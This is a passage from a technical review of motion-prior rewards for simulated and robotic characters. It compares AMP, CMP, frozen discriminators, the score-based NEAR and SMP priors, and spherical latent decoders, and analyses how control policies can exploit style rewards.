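A further technique starts from a policy that already has part of the required style. Xu and colleagues freeze a trained walking policy, for example, and train a second policy that outputs its own action plus a weight for each joint:

action = new action + weight × walking policy's action

The new policy can keep the walking action for the legs and mostly replace it for the arms. Training a complex task from scratch took 15 to 30 hours, while adding to an existing policy took half an hour to two hours. Since the character can walk from the start, the policy is less likely to give up its gait while it searches for the first task reward.

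### Weights that change during training

A designer can also change the weights during training, for instance by emphasizing style until the character can walk and then shifting weight to the task. Such a schedule can help the policy avoid a local optimum, but it can't remove an exploit that exists under the final weights, because only those weights determine which motion earns the most reward at the end of training.

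*DAMP*, which trains a 1.2-metre humanoid to walk on difficult terrain without cameras, describes "dynamic reward interpolation" between task and style. The reward is a weighted sum with coefficients α and β, but the paper gives neither their values nor a rule for changing them. Its ablation removes the style reward and the discriminator's training, so it doesn't compare changing weights with fixed ones. The ablation table shows the average difficulty level the robot reached in simulation.

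| Terrain | With style reward | Without style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 5.76 | 4.74 |
| Slope | 5.84 | 4.89 |
| Rough ground with kerbs | 5.89 | 4.32 |

Here the style reward improved task performance. Without it, the robot moved asymmetrically, and on the most complex real terrain it lifted its legs too high and knocked its ankles together. Because a style reward can help a policy find a gait that works better for the task, a designer who assumes the two rewards always conflict might set the style weight too low.

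Even without the style reward, the policy was trained on *DAMP*'s task reward, which includes terms for posture, joint positions and the time each foot spends in the air. If the air-time term counts once per step, these terms supply 3.0 of the 5.2 points available from the positive terms listed, and following the commanded velocity supplies the other 2.2. The ablation therefore measures what a motion prior adds to an already detailed reward.

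Yang and colleagues' schedule for joint tracking made little difference. But it balanced two kinds of imitation, so a schedule that balances task reward against style reward could behave differently.

### Style scores that depend on the task

The two rewards can also conflict because the style reward ignores what the task needs at the moment. A character far from its target should run, and one close to it should walk, but AMP's discriminator compares both with the same collection of clips. Mo and colleagues adapt the style score to the task context, such as the target's position relative to the character. They call their method CMP, and it works in three steps:

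1. Two networks turn the context and a ten-frame piece of motion into codes. The similarity of the codes measures how relevant the motion is to the context. Training makes the codes similar when a motion did better than predicted in that context, while a second loss keeps the context codes close to those of the reference clips.
2. Each reference clip gets a weight proportional to exp(0.5 × similarity).
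3. A small network, the adapter, learns from the weighted clips and the policy's own motion. It adds a context-dependent correction to the ordinary discriminator's output.

Only reference clips get these weights, so a motion that exploits the task can't become a positive example for the discriminator.

Mo and colleagues kept the task and style reward weights at 0.5 each and trained AMP with and without their method. With the method, task return rose on all five tasks, for example from 408 to 467 for reaching a location and from 299 to 480 for steering. The ablation covers two of the tasks, with three training runs per version.

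| Version | Return, dribbling a ball | Return, dodging a ball |
|---|---|---|
| AMP | 319 ± 10 | 424 ± 2 |
| Adapter with equal clip weights | 441 ± 30 | 430 ± 29 |
| Adapter with shuffled clip weights | 453 ± 7 | 434 ± 47 |
| Without the loss tied to reference clips | 447 ± 8 | 458 ± 19 |
| Full method | 456 ± 5 | 458 ± 12 |

For dribbling, the adapter produced 89 per cent of the improvement even with all clips weighted equally. Weighting clips by relevance mainly made learning faster. The full method reached 80 per cent of AMP's final return in 280 million steps, compared with 370 million with equal weights. For dodging, the full method had a higher average return than the other adapters, but their results varied too much to establish the size of the benefit.

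The gain with equal weights is hard to explain. An ideal discriminator that receives the context but weights all clips equally would push the policy to use every clip in every context, including slow walking toward distant targets. The improvement may therefore come from something other than the idea that motivated the method.

Mo and colleagues also tested unbalanced data by repeating every walking clip 100 times. AMP's return for reaching a location fell from 408 to 361, while their method's fell only from 467 to 454. But the similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the weights of two clips can differ by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. That is too small to offset a hundredfold imbalance, so the context-dependent correction must help in some other way.

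Mo and colleagues report task returns but leave direct measurement of motion quality to future work. The adapter may therefore have partly weakened the style reward and let the policy pursue the task more freely. Raising AMP's task weight could have a similar effect. Their method also can't supply motions missing from the data.

### Comparing methods at equal style

AMP, the robot dog study and CMP each report results for a single pair of weights. To compare two methods fairly, researchers would have to train each one with a range of weights and measure both task performance and style every time.

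Suppose method A scores 0.80 on task and 0.60 on style, while method B scores 0.70 on both. Neither is clearly better. If raising A's style weight changes its scores to 0.75 on task and 0.72 on style, A beats B on both, and the first comparison only showed that the designers had balanced the two rewards differently.

The style score shouldn't come from the discriminator that trained either policy. Each discriminator has learned to reject the motions typical of its own policy, so the two can score the same gait differently. Human raters could compare videos without knowing which method produced them, and measurements of foot sliding, joint jitter and energy use could identify specific faults. Every setting also needs several training runs, because results can vary widely between them. In the dodging test, the standard deviation between runs with shuffled weights was 47, larger than the full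 method's gain of 34 over AMP.

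## Fixed and score-based motion priors in place of a co-trained discriminator

Retraining AMP's discriminator removes many exploits but keeps changing the reward. Several newer methods train the motion prior once, before the policy, and then freeze it. This makes the reward steadier, but any error in the prior remains throughout training, and the policy may have hundreds of millions of steps to find it.

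### Freezing a trained discriminator

The simplest fixed prior is the frozen discriminator from a finished AMP run, but it tends to be unreliable for a new policy. By the end of the run, the old policy moves much like the reference clips, so the discriminator's most recent negative examples are nearly correct movements. The replay buffer no longer holds the flailing from early training, so the discriminator's scores are largely arbitrary for a new policy, which starts by flailing.

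A fixed prior can also give a strange movement a score near 1. That movement then earns almost the full reward, while a good imitator earns about 0.75, and the prior is never retrained to lower the score.

*SMP* (Mu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this by training one policy with AMP, freezing its discriminator, and training a new policy on the same task. For the first two rows of the table, characters had to reach a location using one of 12 walking styles, and a separate classifier checked whether the motion had the requested style.

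| Measure | AMP, retrained | AMP, frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Motion in the requested style (share) | 0.962 | 0.205 |
| Task return in those styles | 0.874 | 0.771 |
| Task return, steering | 0.634 | 0.243 |
| Task return, matching a target speed | 0.904 | 0.158 |
| Position error, walking clip (m) | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Position error, cartwheel clip (m) | 0.043 | 0.419 |

The frozen discriminator's accuracy fell while the new policy trained, so the policy was learning to produce motion that the discriminator mistook for recorded motion. In the "aeroplane" style, with arms outstretched, the policy reached its targets as well as with ordinary AMP (0.871 against 0.867), but the classifier never recognized the style. Together, these results are good evidence that the policy exploited the discriminator. In steering and speed matching, the policy also did the task badly, presumably because the faulty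 style reward favoured movements that were useless for the task.

The policy doesn't find an exploit every time. For the "chicken" style, the recognized share averaged 0.306 with a standard deviation of 0.530, as it would if one of three runs reached 0.92 and the other two reached 0. A single successful run with a frozen discriminator is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator is safe to reuse.

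### Learning the way back from noise

Score-based priors don't need a policy to supply negative examples. They use noise instead:

1. The software takes a short piece of reference motion, described by a list of features, and adds random noise of a known size.
2. A network learns to predict the noise, which is equivalent to learning the direction from the noisy motion back toward the data.
3. Training repeats this with many sizes of noise.
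4. The designer freezes the network and uses it to compute a reward for the policy's motion.

In statistics, the score is the direction in which a point's probability rises fastest, which has nothing to do with a discriminator's score D. Suppose the data contain a single knee angle of 60 degrees. After adding noise with standard deviation σ,

score = (60 − angle)/σ²

A knee at 20 degrees is two standard deviations from the data if σ is 20, so training includes such angles and the network learns to increase them. If σ is 5, the same knee is eight standard deviations away, and the network's output there is unreliable because such angles almost never appear in training. Large noise therefore provides guidance far from the data, though small noise is more precise close to it.

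A reward defined far from the data can still be wrong there. Diwan and colleagues note that covering the whole space would require infinitely large noise, so in practice the largest noise only has to cover the worst motion the policy is likely to produce. Gaussian noise also perturbs each feature independently, while a policy's mistakes are often smooth and coordinated, as in a shuffling gait. Few noisy samples resemble such a gait, so the network may have little basis for scoring it.

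### NEAR and its switching noise levels

NEAR, the method Diwan and colleagues propose, trains a network to output a single number, the energy, whose slope matches these directions. They define the energy to be higher for transitions closer to the data. Training uses standardized features and 50 noise levels, from 20 down to 0.01.

The policy starts with the largest noise level. The software moves to the next smaller level when the policy's average energy has risen by a set percentage since the last switch. It moves back if the energy falls by that percentage. This is meant to give broad guidance first and sharper guidance later.

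The formula limits what this switching can do:

energy at noise level σ = energy from the network / σ

Each switch reduces σ by about 14 per cent, which multiplies the energy by about 1.17. The reward becomes steeper, but it still ranks any two transitions in the same order. Switching can therefore help the policy search, but it can't remove an exploit.

Diwan and colleagues found that the return often dropped at a switch, and they suggest that the new energy function was poorly defined for some of the policy's motions. A simpler possible cause is that the formula divides the energy by σ. If the policy's energy is negative, a smaller σ makes it more negative even though the motion is the same.

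The reward also depends on the policy's recent performance. The software subtracts the policy's recent average reward from each new reward, divides the difference by 10 and applies tanh. A policy that only matches its recent average therefore receives about zero reward per step, however good its motion is.

The table compares NEAR with AMP after five training runs each. Pose error ignores where the body is in the room.

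| Motion | Clips | Pose error, NEAR (m) | Pose error, AMP (m) | Root speed, NEAR (m/s) | Root speed, AMP (m/s) | Root speed, clips (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.25 | 1.87 | 1.31 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 3.52 | 3.79 | 3.55 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
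| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.05 |

NEAR did about as well as AMP when it had many clips of walking or running, and it matched the clips' speed more closely. It did worse on the other four motions, especially those with a single clip. Diwan and colleagues explain that AMP only has to separate two sets of samples, while NEAR has to model the whole distribution of the data, which is hard with so few examples.

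When combined with tasks, NEAR achieved a higher task return than AMP for walking to a target (2.75 against 2.23) and running to one (1.74 against −0.15). Its return was slightly lower for reaching a target and punching it (3.6 against 3.85), and varied much more between runs. Switching noise levels made no clear difference to walking or running. For the crane pose, switching reduced the pose error from 1.38 to 0.94 m, although the runs without it varied widely.

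The root speeds suggest that a policy may be able to score well by standing still. The punching policy moved at 0.01 m/s, compared with 0.16 m/s in the clips. Diwan and colleagues measured the 20 rollouts with the highest rewards out of several thousand, so this policy was typically almost still when it scored best. The mummy walk averaged 0.33 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.40 m/s, which suggests that the policy barely walked in some runs.

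The NEAR paper doesn't discuss these speeds or report how much energy a proper punch would have, so the cause could be an exploit or a local optimum. It does warn that policies trained with either NEAR or AMP can settle on poor behaviour when the data contain the same transition in both directions. A punch goes out and comes back along a similar path, so small back-and-forth movements might score well even if the policy never completes a punch.

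### SMP and reuse across tasks

Mu and colleagues' score-matching motion priors (SMP) use a diffusion model, a network that generates motion by removing noise step by step. To compute the reward, the software takes the policy's last ten frames, adds noise at three fixed levels out of 50 (levels 8, 15 and 22), and compares the noise it added with the noise the network predicts:

reward = exp(−w × average over the three levels of [squared error/running mean of that error])

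The reward is high when the motion resembles the data, because the network can then predict the noise accurately. The running mean keeps any one noise level from dominating. If the mean follows the policy's errors, as the name suggests, the reward for a given motion changes as the policy improves, even though the network is frozen. A tightening kernel has a similar effect.

Using three fixed levels makes the reward far less noisy than the earlier score-based approach of drawing one level at random. Mu and colleagues scored one high-kneed walking clip 1,024 times. The variance of the error was 1.14 with random levels and about 0.00001 with three fixed levels, while the mean stayed close to the 1.31 measured with random levels.

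With random noise levels, the policy trained on a backflip tended to stand still or fall backward, and its position error was 0.195 m. With fixed levels, it learned the flip, and the error was 0.069 m. Standing still was probably a local optimum that a noisy reward made harder to leave. The comparison doesn't settle this, because random levels include very high noise, which makes standing and flipping hard to tell apart.

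The next experiment used a single prior, trained on running clips, for three tasks. It used a second prior, trained on three seconds of walking, jogging and running, for the target-speed task.

| Task | Return without a prior | Return, AMP | Return, SMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.901 | 0.634 | 0.914 |
| Reaching a location | 0.615 | 0.737 | 0.793 |
| Dodging a ball | 0.277 | 0.233 | 0.733 |
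| Matching a target speed | 0.905 | 0.904 | 0.918 |

Mu and colleagues also trained a single prior on 20 hours of motion in 100 styles and selected a style by giving the network a label. Over the 12 styles tested, the classifier recognized the requested style in 96.2 per cent of the motion, the same average as for AMP, which needed a separate discriminator for each style. The prior did worse on skipping, at 64.6 per cent against 98.5 for AMP. On six single clips, both methods had an average position error of 0.046 m, compared with 0.246 m for the frozen discriminator.

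So a fixed prior need not fail the way a frozen discriminator does, but it is less clear that policies can't exploit SMP's rewards. The style classifier only assigns a label, and it might label a zombie walk correctly even if the character jitters. For the tasks in the table above, the evidence of natural motion comes from videos. The returns also aren't quite comparable, because Mu and colleagues gave AMP equal task and style weights on every task but chose SMP's weights for each task.

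In the ball-dodging task, the character learned to jump and dodge although the data contained only running. Mu and colleagues regard these moves as human-like, but the combined reward accepted movements outside the data, so it might also accept less desirable ones.

### When the average pose scores best

A simplified calculation shows why a fixed score-based reward could favour standing still. Suppose every motion feature x in the data is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the software mixes motion and noise in equal parts:

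noisy value = √0.5 × x + √0.5 × noise

The best possible network predicts the noise as √0.5 times the noisy value, and its expected squared error works out to

error = 0.25 × (x² + 1)

| Motion | Expected error per feature | Reward, exp(−error) |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature exactly at its average | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Typical recorded motion | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Every feature two standard deviations out | 1.25 | 0.29 |

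A body frozen in the average pose would earn more than genuine recorded motion. By the test of comparing returns, this is an exploit.

Real motion data don't follow a single bell curve, so the average of many running poses is a pose no runner holds. A network can detect this at low noise, but at high noise the details disappear and the data look much more like a single bell curve. Mu and colleagues warn that too much noise may encourage "generic or averaged behaviors". When they used only high noise levels (29, 36 and 43), the cartwheel error rose from 0.043 to 0.172 m, although the backflip was unaffected.

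Low noise doesn't help if the data include a lot of standing, because a standing character then matches the data. Retraining the discriminator, as AMP does, would reduce the reward for such repetition, but a fixed prior can't do this. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that SMP is prone to mode collapse and that the problem gets worse as the dataset grows.

The task reward usually makes idling less attractive, and a designer can strengthen this effect by capping the style reward. In a box-carrying task, Mu and colleagues capped it at 0.3 or the current task reward, whichever was larger, because the clips record contact with objects imprecisely. With a style weight of 0.5, the cap also lowers the most a character can earn from style by standing naturally beside the box, from 0.5 per step to 0.15.

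Fixed priors have a practical advantage because researchers can score the intended motion and the learned one with the same network and compare the results. With SMP, they would also have to hold the running means constant. A motion produced by a good tracking policy would be a fairer standard than the raw clip, since the body can perform it. Neither Diwan and colleagues nor Mu and colleagues report this comparison.

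In 2026, Mo and colleagues applied their context-aware method to SMP as well as AMP. They keep SMP's network frozen but add the same kind of adapter, which makes the prior less fixed. The adapter needs the original clips, which SMP otherwise lets designers discard, and it can introduce its own errors.

### Restricting actions instead of scoring motion

Another kind of prior limits what the policy can do. In Zhu and colleagues' system, for example, a high-level policy chooses codes, and a decoder turns them into actions. If every code produced natural movement, the high-level policy could pursue its task without a style reward.

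In *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such a decoder from two hours of combat motion. They first trained a tracking policy to imitate the clips. An encoder then turned each tracking goal into a code on the surface of a sphere, and the decoder learned to reproduce the tracking policy's action from the code and the body's current state.

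This leaves most of the sphere without meaning, because the clips use only some of the codes. Tan and colleagues therefore also train the decoder on random codes, with the loss

loss = exp(−β × distance between codes) × extra weight × (action from random code − tracker's action)²

The distance is measured from the code for the current goal, and β is a constant. The extra weight increases when a discriminator scores the action from the random code as unlike the tracker's. Nearby codes should then produce similar actions.

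On a high-dimensional sphere, however, two random points are nearly always about the same distance apart. A typical random code would then be pulled almost equally toward the tracker's actions for many different goals. The average of those actions minimizes the squared loss, and it may be stable without matching any recorded technique.

To test stability, Tan and colleagues ran the decoder with random codes 1,000 times and counted how often the character was still upright after 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds. It survived much more often than PULSE, an earlier decoder whose codes have no fixed length, so random samples can fall in regions where it had little training. ASE's character stayed upright, but its motions were repetitive. Survival alone is weak evidence of naturalness, since a character that stood still under every code would always survive. Tan and colleagues also show varied punches,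 kicks and footwork, and they saw no significant foot sliding.

Random codes are a much easier test than a high-level policy. A bad code that comes up once in 100,000 random draws hardly affects survival, but if it earns task reward, reinforcement learning will select it repeatedly. Putting all codes on a sphere stops the policy from choosing extreme values, as it could with PULSE, but doesn't restrict the order in which the policy chooses codes.

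The order of actions can be unnatural even if each action is reasonable on its own. If the policy switched between a code for a jab and a code for pulling back 15 times a second, the fist would tremble in front of the opponent. In Tan and colleagues' two-player fights, the high-level reward counts only hits and knockouts, so trembling would be an exploit if it produced more hits than full punches. They report human-like striking and evasion, but the reward does not penalize trembling.

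AMP scores every transition while the policy learns its task, so an unnatural sequence can lower the policy's style reward. A decoder imposes no such penalty unless the designer adds one. Choosing codes less often, as ASE's high-level policy does at six times a second, rules out the fastest switching. Zhu and colleagues go further by penalizing departures from a learned prior over codes, which discourages codes that are unusual in the current state. However, the designer has to choose a weight for this penalty, and so must again balance style against the task.
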